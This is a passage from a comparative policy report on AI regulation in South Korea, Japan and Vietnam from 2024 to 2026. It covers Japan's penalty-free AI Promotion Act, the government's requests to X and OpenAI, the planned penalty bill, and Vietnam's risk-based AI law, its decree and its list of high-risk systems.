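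The two delays differ, however, because Europe postponed the high-risk duties themselves, while South Korea kept its duties and postponed the penalties. Europe's transparency duties for chatbots and generated content began to apply on 2 August 2026. A South Korean company that asked for the same treatment as its European rivals would therefore be asking for more time on high-impact AI, but not on notices and labels.

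The European amendment postponed some duties but also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if making such images is the system's purpose, or a foreseeable result that its safeguards do not reliably prevent. South Korea's Act would only require a label on such an image.

### Ethics principles after the statute

South Korea's government has meanwhile gone back to writing voluntary principles. Since December 2025, the science ministry and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body, have been preparing national AI ethics principles, according to ZDNet Korea. The working group and advisers for the principles are separate from the people revising the Act, so the two texts could use different concepts for the same problem.

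Governments usually try out principles and then make some of them binding. South Korea did this between 2020 and 2024, but its Act also provides for new ethics principles, which have a legal basis but are not enforceable. These could help fill gaps in the Act, for example by recommending that hospitals tell patients about an AI diagnosis. The risk is that companies will treat the statute as the complete list of what they owe the public and the principles as optional.

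The government also plans ethics standards and impact assessments for AI in the public sector, under a plan the interior ministry presented to the cabinet on 25 August (Park Dong-hyun, *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담*, 2026). These could have more effect than principles for companies, because a government can give orders to its own agencies. They would also go beyond the Act's duty of effort for private operators. But New York's comptroller criticised that city for letting its agencies assess and report their own AI systems, and South Korea's assessments could have the same weakness unless somebody outside each agency checks them.

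## Japan's AI law without penalties, 2025 and 2026

Japan's parliament passed a general AI law on 28 May 2025, five months after South Korea's National Assembly passed its own. The South Korean Act gave companies duties, and the ministry then postponed the fines. The Japanese Act has no fines and gives officials no power to issue orders or inspect companies. By November 2026 the Japanese government was preparing a bill to add penalties, partly because some companies had refused to cooperate with its investigations.

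### Why legislate at all

Japan's government still preferred guidelines to regulation when it started work on an AI law. In July 2024, three months after two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, a study group began considering what legal framework the country needed. It met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to an official summary of its interim report. The group noted that many people in Japan were uneasy about AI and that the country lagged behind others in developing and using it.

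The Cabinet Office's page on the Act still gives both of these problems as reasons for the law, and the two are connected if distrust keeps people from using AI. The evidence on distrust is mixed. In February 2026 the secretariat of Japan's Consumer Commission surveyed 1,442 users of generative AI and found that more than half trusted it, but the survey excluded people who had not used it.

The government also wanted to establish a central AI policy headquarters and a national strategy in law. The interim report that its AI Strategic Council adopted on 26 December 2024 recommended both, along with a legal basis for requesting information from Japanese and foreign companies. The aim was for officials to be able to find the cause of a serious problem and advise companies on it, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The report recommended regulation only where the government could not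 expect companies to act voluntarily.

Part of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025 and the rest on 1 September. The prime minister chairs the new headquarters, and every other minister is a member.

### Four articles on safety

Most of the Act's 28 articles concern the government's own tasks, such as funding research and sharing computing facilities. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has four articles directly relevant to safety.

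Article 3 contains the basic principles. Its fourth paragraph recognises that improper use of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It calls for transparency "and other necessary measures" but doesn't specify who has to take them.

Article 7 covers companies that develop AI, provide it or use it in their business, including employers that screen applicants with bought software. South Korea's ministry excluded such employers from the main duties there. Under Article 7, companies must endeavour to use AI actively, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes cooperation as another duty to endeavour, but the official translation doesn't support this. Under Articles 6 and 8, research institutes and citizens "are to endeavor" to cooperate, but businesses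 "must cooperate".

The more strongly worded duty, to cooperate with government measures, has little effect so far because the Act attaches no consequence to refusing, and because the duty requires nothing in particular until the government adopts a measure that does. Under the weaker duty, the only thing every company must endeavour to do is use more AI.

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study AI trends, analyse cases where improper use has infringed people's rights, and consider what to do about them. Officials can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures", but the article gives them no power to demand documents or enter offices. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, told the government's expert panel in April 2026 that information-gathering under Article 16 was voluntary,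 according to the panel's minutes.

Japan's AI law gives officials a statutory basis for administrative guidance on AI, so they no longer have to rely on their ministry's general jurisdiction, as officials did for guidance in the 1970s. But the Administrative Procedure Act still forbids them to treat a company worse for declining a request.

### Can the government name a company?

The Act's text does not include a power to publicly name companies that break the rules, though many descriptions of the Act say it does. According to these descriptions, Japanese companies will behave well to protect their reputations. FPF traces the idea to Japanese news reports. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a law firm's guide, also mentions public disclosure.

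No article of the Act mentions naming companies. The official English summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, lists "guidance, advice and announcement", which sounds like a power to publicise, but "announcement" looks like a loose translation. The corresponding line in a Japanese overview from the Cabinet Office (2025) is "guidance, advice and provision of information", which matches Article 16.

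The government could probably still publish a company's name, as information for the public or as one of the "other necessary measures". A company named for declining a request might object that this is the kind of worse treatment the procedure law forbids. That argument would be weaker under Japan's law on keeping older workers employed, which has a specific procedure for publicising a company's failure to follow a recommendation.

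### The December guidelines and the first plan

The four articles contain little detail, so the Act's practical content depends on the texts written under it. On 19 December 2025, the headquarters adopted the guidelines required by Article 13, titled "Guidelines on Ensuring Appropriateness". Ministries have since prepared more detailed guidelines consistent with them. All of these guidelines rely on companies to act voluntarily.

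The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan four days later. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Post-election Japan AI policy*, describes it as a strategy for spreading AI rather than a regulatory code. The plan included more than 1 trillion yen of investment, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL. It also aimed to expand Japan's AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI models, to about 200 staff, roughly the size of its British counterpart.

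A law that relies on cooperation should involve companies in writing the guidelines, but the government rushed its consultations. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that companies had less than a week to comment on the plan's revision in June 2026 and a similarly short time for the December guidelines. It asked for about a month. The June consultation still drew about 9,000 comments, though Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the expert panel, suspected that AI bots had written many of them.

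### AI agents, testing and the Safety Institute

Version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business appeared on 31 March 2026, with 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes. According to TIMEWELL, it was the first version to address AI agents and physical AI. It didn't settle how companies should govern agents. The minutes of the panel's June meeting record Fukuoka saying that the guidelines and the economy ministry's guide to civil liability had both left a full treatment of agents for later. He thought uncertainty over who was responsible for an agent's mistakes was discouraging Japanese companies from using agents at all.

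His point is a problem for the Act, which was designed on the assumption that light rules encourage companies to use AI. An unclear rule can discourage companies from using it too, even if nobody enforces the rule.

The ministries also had an expert group revising the guidelines' risk section. The group had met three times by 26 October, but the officials' briefing papers stayed private, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026).

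*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's July 2026 revision, discusses agents much more than the first plan did. It lists three dangers: malfunctions that spread from one system to another, confusion over responsibility, and cyberattacks that agents carry out by themselves. In response, the government promised rules for public bodies that use agents and further study of who should be liable for harm.

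In the revised plan, the government wants the Safety Institute to evaluate the most capable models before they threaten national security, rather than only asking companies to check their own products. The institute would also collect information on incidents and weaknesses, and its evaluation results are supposed to inform government rules and guidelines. The government promises to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute and recruit more technical staff, but the Act does not require developers to give the institute models to test.

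The Cabinet Office also drafted a code for generative AI, the *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*. It uses the "comply or explain" approach from corporate governance, which Singapore had tried and abandoned for long-serving directors.

### Grok and the request to X

The best-known test of the new powers came in January 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people on the social network X. On 16 January the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements. X had not yet responded, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

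The government had also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the problem. Officials might issue guidance under the AI law if nothing improved, according to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Onoda said the government would also consider legal measures, and hinted at similar action against other platforms, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

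By then Grok's developer, xAI, had already restricted it. The company had limited image generation the week before. On 14 January, two days before Japan's request became public, it announced that it had blocked users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Japanese officials may have contacted X earlier that week, so the request could have contributed. But Britain, Canada and Malaysia had also complained, and there is no particular reason to credit Japan.

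It is unclear whether X ever sent the plan or whether the Cabinet Office issued formal guidance. Officials started with a request, which hardly required a new law, and kept Article 16 guidance in reserve as the tougher option. But companies are free to ignore guidance too, so X risked little more than a second request by not complying.

The government had taken a similar approach to OpenAI a few months earlier. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, and users were soon making clips that closely resembled Japanese anime. On 6 October, less than a week after the release, the Cabinet Office asked the company to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* reports that Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and ruling-party politician, suggested using Article 16 if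 the violations continued. Officials could then have asked OpenAI to explain the tool's filters and how it handled requests to delete videos, according to heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*.

### The first investigations

The Cabinet Office's clearest uses of Article 16 are two studies whose findings it presented in September 2025, in *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*. In one, officials examined about 50 web apps with a reputation for producing sexual deepfake images and found that only a few still could. Cloud companies had suspended the others, or told them to stop, for violating the companies' terms of service.

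Downloadable software was a much bigger problem. Officials found at least 10,000 programs online that could generate images or video, some of which could make sexual deepfakes. Instructions simple enough for a schoolchild to follow were circulating, and nobody could suspend a program once it had been downloaded. At the end of the study, officials promised to keep monitoring the problem and consider countermeasures. The government therefore knew about the general problem four months before the Grok scandal, but had looked for it mainly in obscure apps.

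The second study covered AI in hiring and staff appraisal. Officials interviewed several leading developers and several employers. The developers described measures for fairness and transparency, and the employers said that people made the final decisions. The study found no major problems and noted that few Japanese companies used such systems. It cited OECD figures that put the use of AI in staff appraisal at 11 per cent in Japan and 90 per cent in the United States.

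This is weak evidence that the systems were fair, since officials relied on what companies told them. The study warned that some newer suppliers of AI interviews might be less careful. Careless suppliers are also less likely to agree to talk to officials, and Article 16 does not let officials compel them to.

In November 2026 a government working group disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The group did not identify the companies or the inquiries. If naming companies was meant to be the Act's unwritten sanction, the government did not use it here, despite a clear opportunity.

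### The case for a law without penalties

The criminal code and industry-specific laws still apply to AI, and the Cabinet Office presents the Act as an addition to them. The hiring study mentions a case in which existing law worked. A trade union complained to Tokyo's labour relations commission that a company would not disclose enough about how it used AI to appraise staff. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to disclose information properly and explained that a person would make the final assessment.

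The workers obtained an explanation and human oversight through labour law before Japan had an AI law, but they had a union to bargain for them, which a rejected job applicant does not have.

The second argument is flexibility. The government revised its plan after less than seven months and intends to revise it about once a year. South Korea's ministry, which had to specify enforceable duties, was still working on two notices nine months after its Act took effect. When a product such as Sora 2 causes trouble, Japanese officials can also contact the company within days, without first deciding whether it belongs to a legal category.

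Supporters also expect companies to comply without penalties. FPF thinks the risk of damage to their brands may deter Japanese companies from non-compliance, and Fukuoka told the panel that the AI Guidelines for Business had become the standard reference for AI governance inside these companies. Large Japanese companies have also been quick to report on the Hiroshima code. It is therefore plausible that well-known companies with close ties to the government will show high compliance. The labour laws give reason to doubt that other companies will do the same, since most employers had not acted on the duty to endeavour to offer work until age 70.

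### Objections

The lack of a sanction matters most for companies that have something to hide. A careful developer will explain its safeguards when an official asks, but a careless one can decline, which leaves officials with the least information about the systems they are most worried about. A small fine for refusing to answer would help with this even if the law contained no other duties.

The law is also weak against foreign companies. The government sent both of its best-known requests to American companies, and neither needed a Japanese licence to operate. X has tens of millions of users in Japan and so has a market to protect, but the government can use that as leverage only if it is prepared to restrict the service, and the AI law gives it no power to do so.

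The Act also gives no rights to people harmed by AI. Someone whose photograph Grok has altered cannot use the Act to demand an explanation, force the company to respond or claim damages, and must rely on other laws, such as those protecting reputation. The revised plan provides for more public advice services and help for companies setting up complaint systems. But Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher on the expert panel, found too little in it about who would be accountable and warned against leaving gaps in responsibility.

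### A bill with penalties

At the panel's meeting in June 2026, its chair announced a working group on the legal framework. The group first met on 28 October and outlined an amendment within three weeks. On 27 November it discussed an outline of the bill itself, which the government planned to submit to parliament soon, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Shiozaki, who had suggested using Article 16 against OpenAI a year earlier, spoke at the meeting as a state minister.

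The November proposals cover only AI that could play a central part in a disaster, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with biological weapons. Providers of such systems would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. The proposals would cover foreign providers if people in Japan used their systems to a certain extent. Companies that only build on somebody else's model would probably not have the same duties.

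The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company could be penalised for failing to report as required or for defying the government afterwards, but not for neglecting safety itself. This is milder than a plan reported in October, when the government was also considering fines for companies that neglected to prevent cyberattacks, according to iNews24's *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026).

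A practical advantage of indirect penalties is that parliament doesn't have to decide which safety measures a model needs before anyone has seen it. But officials have to discover a danger before they can order a company to deal with it. The reporting duty would help mainly after something had gone wrong. Before that, much would depend on whether the Safety Institute could test the models. The institute would have a larger role under the outline, but that role is not defined.

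Companies disagreed about how much the law should require. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted its reports on the Hiroshima code to count towards the legal duty. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases such as serious damage within Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, worried that Japanese companies would carry the whole burden if the rules did not reach foreign ones.

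All three positions fit the companies' interests. Anthropic already publishes much of what it proposed to make compulsory, and a legal duty would make its rivals do the same work. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and a rule for all developers would ease the commercial pressure that weakened the Seoul commitments.

If parliament passes the bill soon, Japan will have added penalties to its AI law within about two years. The equal opportunity law took twelve years just to replace duties of effort with bans. With the AI law, the government had less time to observe companies' behavior, but it learned fairly quickly that some would not answer questions. It was also reacting to a growing threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and could cite binding rules in California and the European Union.

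### The seven provisions

The guidelines are currently not binding, and the Act has no penalty for ignoring them. The table shows whom the guidelines address, what they request and how specific the requests are, and then what the November proposals would change.

| Provision | Whom the guidelines address | What they request | How exactly | Change under the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and labelling | Developers, providers and business users | Tell people when AI is in use | Each company chooses how | None |
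| Risk assessment | Developers, providers and business users | Assess risks according to the company's role | No level of acceptable risk | Duty to take safety measures, for the most dangerous systems |
| Human oversight | Developers, providers and business users | Involve human judgement where appropriate | Each company decides; agents need further work | None |
| Testing | Developers, providers and business users | Check that systems work | No pass mark | Larger role for the Safety Institute |
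| Incident reporting | Developers of the most advanced systems | Share information on incidents | No deadline | Duty to report serious harm, with a penalty |
| Frontier models | Developers of the most advanced systems | Follow the Hiroshima code | 11 actions, no danger thresholds | Safety duty, with a penalty for defying orders |
| Explanation and redress | Developers, providers and business users | Explain the system; name someone responsible | Each company decides how much to explain | None |

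All seven provisions count as kept under the scheme used for the other countries, because the voluntary guidelines have survived alongside the Act with about the same force. The bill would strengthen incident reporting, the rules for frontier models, and risk assessment for the most dangerous systems. It would not protect job applicants from unfair hiring software, which can harm many people without causing a disaster.

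## Vietnam moves from principles to a risk-based law, 2024 to 2026

Vietnam's government published its voluntary AI guide in June 2024, and the National Assembly passed a general AI law just under 18 months later, on 10 December 2025. South Korea took four years to go from its ethics standards to its Act. Unlike Japan's law, Vietnam's contains bans, mandatory assessments and a duty to report accidents. By early December 2026, however, the deadline for its strictest duties was still months away, and the government had apparently not yet set fines for breaking them.

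### From party resolution to circular

Vietnam is a one-party state, and its major laws usually start with the Communist Party. The Politburo, the party's leading body, adopts a resolution that sets policy direction. A ministry drafts a law to carry out the resolution, and the National Assembly passes it, often as a framework that leaves many details to government decrees. The prime minister also issues decisions on matters such as official lists, and ministries issue circulars with technical rules.

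A statement quoted in Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) called the AI law "an urgent requirement to institutionalise the Politburo's resolutions". Once the party leadership wanted such a law, the legislature had little reason to debate whether the country needed one. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, shows how quickly the rest followed. The science ministry opened a public consultation on 29 September 2025 and closed it three weeks later. The bill reached the Assembly on 27 November, and deputies passed it 13 days after that. The vote was 429 out of 434, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). (South Korea's Assembly was nearly as unanimous, so the vote explains less than the timetable does.)

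The Assembly also saved time by leaving details for the government to work out. It did so in 18 of the law's 35 articles, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Deputies therefore did not have to agree on which systems were dangerous or how large a fine should be.

The voluntary guide probably contributed little to any of this. It was only 15 months old when the consultation began, so regulators had little time to learn from it, and there is no sign that the ministry had checked whether anybody followed it. The ministry learned mostly from other countries' laws. According to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, told the Assembly that the safeguards for high-risk systems drew on the European Union and South Korea, and that the measures to promote AI drew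 on Japan.

### An AI chapter that lasted two months

Vietnam had already passed binding rules on AI in a chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law of June 2025, which mainly promotes the technology sector. According to the news site VietNamNet, Article 44 required a system that dealt directly with people to tell them it was AI unless this was obvious. AI-generated products on an official list also needed marks that users or detection software could recognise.

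Le and Do point out in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law* that less than three months after that law passed, the government had drafted another law to replace the chapter. The chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, and the AI law repealed it on 1 March. Labelling was therefore the first of the seven provisions to become binding in Vietnam, though the chapter containing it was already due to be replaced. A company that designed its labels in January had to check them again in March, and again in May when the decree arrived.

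### What the drafts lost

The public drafts of autumn 2025 were closer to European law than the final text is. Version 2.0, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 6 October and carries the name of the National Assembly (*Quốc hội*). By 10 October, Quốc hội's draft had reached version 5.0. The table compares the main points of the autumn drafts with the law.

| Subject | Drafts of autumn 2025 | Law of 10 December 2025 |
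|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four, the highest being "unacceptable" | Three, with a separate article on prohibited acts |
| Social scoring | Banned if it led to unfair treatment in unrelated settings | No mention |
| Explanation | Right to ask how a high-risk system reached a decision | General information about how the system works |
| General-purpose models | Defined, together with their "systemic risk" | Mentioned only as technology for Vietnam to develop |
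| Oversight | National commission chaired by the prime minister | Science ministry in charge |
| Fines | Up to 2 per cent of the previous year's revenue | Left to the government |
| Foreign providers of high-risk systems | All need a representative in Vietnam | All need a contact point, and some a representative |

Although the "unacceptable" tier was removed, the law still bans using AI to manipulate people into serious harm or to exploit children, the elderly and other vulnerable groups. It also bans falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. But the ban on social scoring, which would have covered state agencies as well as companies, was dropped for reasons that are unclear.

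The law drops the right to an explanation that was in the October draft. Under that draft, someone turned down by a lending system could have asked what data the system had used, how it had processed them and why it had reached its result. Under the law, companies instead give affected people a description of how the system operates and a warning about its risks, which could be the same for every applicant.

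The October draft defined systemic risk as the danger that a powerful general-purpose model could cause large-scale harm through the many products built on it, presumably to support duties for developers. The final law has no such duties, and the decree under it classifies AI systems, covering models only when they are components of a particular system, according to index.vn. This may be because the best-known models come from abroad and the state wants to encourage domestic ones.

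The change to fines could be the largest. The law firm Baker McKenzie described an early draft that based fines on a large company's global revenue, and VietNamNet reported a ceiling of 2 per cent. Article 29 of the law provides for administrative sanctions, criminal prosecution and compensation but gives no amounts.

The timetable became stricter, at least on paper. The first draft would have delayed the bans by 12 months and the high-risk duties by 18 months (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The final law contained no such delay for new systems.

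### Who has to do what

The law distinguishes between providers, which put an AI system into use under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Providers classify their own systems before anyone uses them. A high-risk system is one that could significantly harm life, health, rights or national interests. A medium-risk system is one that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, a category that would cover many chatbots and image generators. Everything else is low-risk.

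Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must prepare a file explaining the classification and notify the science ministry through a national online portal. South Korea lets companies ask whether a system is high-impact but does not require them to notify the ministry, so its ministry has no comparable register. Vietnamese officials may also inspect systems and can demand a new classification or suspend a system if they find an error or a dishonest declaration.

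A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before use and again after a significant change. The assessment covers risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, transparency and incident handling. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* explains that a recognised outside organisation must certify the result for some systems, while providers may assess the others themselves.

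Deployers have substantial duties, unlike the employers and hospitals that South Korea's ministry chose to treat only as users. The deployer of a high-risk system must ensure that people can intervene and must inform the people it affects. If the system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. The deployer is not liable if the victim caused the damage on purpose or the cause was beyond anyone's control. This liability gives deployers a financial reason to choose safer systems even without inspections.

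Both groups also have labelling duties. Providers must put machine-readable marks on generated sound, images and video. Deployers must tell the public when such content, or generated text, could mislead people about real events, and must visibly label imitations of real people. But the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-commercial use, so someone who posts a fake video of a neighbour for fun has no duty to label it. The bans on misuse may still apply.

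Vietnam requires every serious incident to be reported, whatever the system's risk level, and even ordinary users must record and report them. The definition of a serious incident includes events that only risk causing significant harm, so it covers some near misses. In South Korea, only developers of the very largest models must report incidents.

### Decree 142

The law took effect on 1 March 2026 without the rules needed to apply it. The Shiv's *Vietnam’s Law on Artificial Intelligence* listed gaps including forms for companies' filings, a technical standard for labels and details of the portal. The government had been consulting on a decree since 9 February and signed it on 30 April, and the decree took effect the next day (Digital Policy Alert).

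Decree 142 made the duties clearer and mostly lighter. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a provider's file has to describe the system's purpose, setting, users, main input data and safeguards. The provider generally does not have to hand over source code or raw training data, and it can reuse a data protection assessment it has already written. The portal automatically issues an identification code when the provider files the notification, so the code shows only that the company has declared its system, not that anyone has read the file.

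The decree can exclude internal tools, office software, technical editing and creative uses from the two higher tiers. Companies may mark generated content with metadata, digital signatures or similar methods. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) adds that deployers can choose how their notices look.

The title of MLex's article indicates that companies also got more time to report incidents than earlier proposals had allowed. The final deadlines are 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones, with a second report due within 15 days. These deadlines are still fairly short. South Korea's first deadline for frontier developers is shorter, at 24 hours, but Vietnam's rule covers far more companies.

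### The 46 high-risk systems

The prime minister's Decision 33 of 30 June specified which systems counted as high-risk, the question that had mattered most to companies. It came into force on 15 August (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, 2026). Only the listed systems carry the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Morrison Foerster counts 31 systems in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in court proceedings.

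LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the full text, has 31 transport entries. Of these, 25 concern aircraft or airports, with entries as specific as software that decides how much fuel a plane needs and software that allocates boarding gates. The list has no entry for hiring, and its two healthcare entries cover only surgical robots, so AI that diagnoses cancer isn't on it. These proportions seem to reflect which ministries sent in detailed proposals more than how dangerous the systems are.

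Most entries apply only if no person checks the result. A lending system is high-risk if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves it, and the loan exceeds a threshold set by the central bank. A bank could therefore avoid all the high-risk duties by having an officer approve each decision, even hastily. South Korea's guideline on high-impact AI has the same weakness.

Only six of the 46 systems need outside certification. Four handle ethnic or religious affairs, for example by deciding who qualifies for government support or by stopping payments on suspicion of fraud. The other two are surgical robots that carry out a doctor's order without a health worker confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification in certain civil cases. Providers of highly automated vehicles may assess themselves, even though the category includes trains and aircraft.

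One of the six certified uses is software that infers people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them. A certificate could confirm that such software has good records and a working off switch, but not whether a government should use it. The deleted ban on social scoring addressed that kind of question.

The list also determines which foreign companies need a representative in Vietnam. The law requires a representative or a commercial presence only if a system needs outside certification. Other foreign providers of high-risk systems need only a legal contact. A popular foreign chatbot is probably medium-risk, so its developer would need none of these. South Korea requires foreign companies with a million daily users to appoint a local representative. Without a similar rule, the Vietnamese ministry may find it harder to reach the companies whose products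 its citizens use most. Tilleke & Gibbins found that the decree had not clarified how the requirement applies to services sold across borders.

### Deadlines in 2027

Companies that were already running a listed system on 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Systems introduced in the six months after 15 August also have until 1 March. In practice, officials cannot enforce the high-risk duties against a listed system before March 2027, although they can suspend one that threatens serious harm.

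The draft's 18-month delay would have ended in July 2027, so Vietnam has almost returned to its original timetable. The Assembly had removed the delay for new systems, but the duties could not begin without a list, and companies needed time to respond to the list once it arrived.

### The portal, the assessors and the fines

The portal is meant to receive classifications and incident reports and to publish the results of assessments and penalties. Tilleke & Gibbins reported on 5 June 2026 that it had not yet opened and that the ministry had announced no formal alternative. A provider that launched a chatbot that month was legally required to notify the ministry but had no official way to do so. Systems for the internal work of party, political, defence and security agencies are exempt from publication on the portal, according to the law firm Viet An Law.

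Conformity assessment needs organisations that can test AI and standards to test it against. In June, companies were still waiting for guidance on assessment methods. The law requires assessors to be independent and technically competent, but there is little evidence so far of how many organisations in Vietnam qualify. With only six systems on the compulsory list, a few assessors might be enough. The other 40 systems depend mostly on self-assessment, and the law promises start-ups and smaller companies free template files and self-assessment tools. These will save them money but may also lead to files that all look the same.

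The government has been quicker to set fines for other technology offences. Decree 401, which covers the digital technology industry, takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). It fines organisations up to 200 million dong, or less than 8,000 US dollars. The offences include failing to supply data to an industry database and deliberately obstructing lawful research or production, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Because the AI law had already removed the AI chapter from the industry law, Decree 401 probably does not cover missing labels or unfinished conformity assessments. Even if it did, the fine would be far smaller than the abandoned penalty of 2 per cent of revenue.

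Penalties for false information seem to be further along. In May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed tougher penalties for people who use AI to create or spread fake content, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). The government issued the decree on cybersecurity and personal data on 19 August (LuatVietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026)). In November, VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) reported that a new data security law forbids using AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order. Some of these rules will help victims of deepfakes, but they also suggest that the state is more willing to punish people for what they say with AI than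 companies for skipping safety tests.

No fine, suspension or recall under the AI law appears to have become public by early December 2026. The main deadlines are still ahead, so this is weak evidence of how strict the ministry will be in 2027.

### Is it a copy of European law?

Many lawyers think Vietnam largely borrowed its law. Rajah & Tann Asia describes much of it as lifted from the EU's AI Act, and Le and Do call it a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries to adopt European rules. But the European system also relies on experienced assessors, detailed standards and regulators in every member state, which take longer to develop than copying a text. Vietnam's first high-risk deadline comes nine months before the EU's postponed date for stand-alone systems. If the assessors and standards are not ready by Vietnam's deadline, companies will fill in self-assessment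 forms and the ministry will have little basis for disputing them.

The law copies European law less closely than this criticism implies. Baker McKenzie (2026) found many European terms in it, but also many discrepancies and vague points. The Assembly left out the most demanding European parts, including the duties for general-purpose models, and added a rule that makes deployers pay for damage even when they have complied.

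The decree and the list also partly answer the objection. An airport operator can read 25 short descriptions and find out fairly quickly whether its software is covered, which most South Korean companies could not do from the phrase "significant effect". The prime minister can add an entry without going back to the Assembly. A sandbox, in which companies try out products under official supervision, may also help officials learn. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (October 2026) reported that Vietnamese generative AI could take part if it met certain conditions.

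However, the list makes the law workable partly by being short. Officials with limited resources can plausibly supervise 46 kinds of system, most of them in places such as airports that already have inspectors. It would be much harder to supervise every employer that uses AI to choose staff, which the list leaves out. The criticism about institutions is stronger for medium-risk systems, because thousands of companies might have to notify the ministry and the portal accepts their declarations automatically. A good early test will be how many notifications arrive in 2027 and how often officials reject one.

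### The seven provisions

In principle, any breach of the law can lead to an administrative sanction or prosecution. The penalty amounts are apparently still missing, so the last column of the table lists the other consequences.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What they must do | How exactly | What follows from a breach, apart from sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and labelling | Providers and deployers | Tell users about AI; mark generated content; label imitations of real people | Choice of technical marks; deployers design notices | Inspection |
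| Risk assessment | Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems; a fuller duty for high-risk | Classify the system and notify the ministry; manage high risks continuously | Official list for high risk; broad definition of medium risk | Reclassification or suspension |
| Human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Make sure people can supervise and step in | No measure of adequate oversight | Failed assessment, so no permission to use the system |
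| Testing | Providers of high-risk systems | Pass a conformity assessment | Subjects listed; methods still incomplete in mid-2026 | No permission to use the system |
| Incident reporting | Everyone from developers to users | Report serious incidents; providers and deployers follow up | Exact deadlines | Suspension, recall or reassessment |
| Frontier models | Nobody | Nothing specific to the model | No threshold | Nothing |
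| Explanation and redress | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Describe the system; deployers compensate for damage | General description only | Civil claim |

The law strengthens labelling and incident reporting, since the 2024 guide included neither. The result for risk assessment and testing is mixed. The guide recommended that developers in general assess risks in advance, for example in a laboratory, whereas the law requires a conformity assessment only for systems on the list. Human oversight is similar, except that the guide allowed other AI systems to supervise and the law requires people to do it. The law also adds a right to compensation for damage from listed systems, but no new right to an explanation, for example for a patient whose AI diagnosis was wrong.

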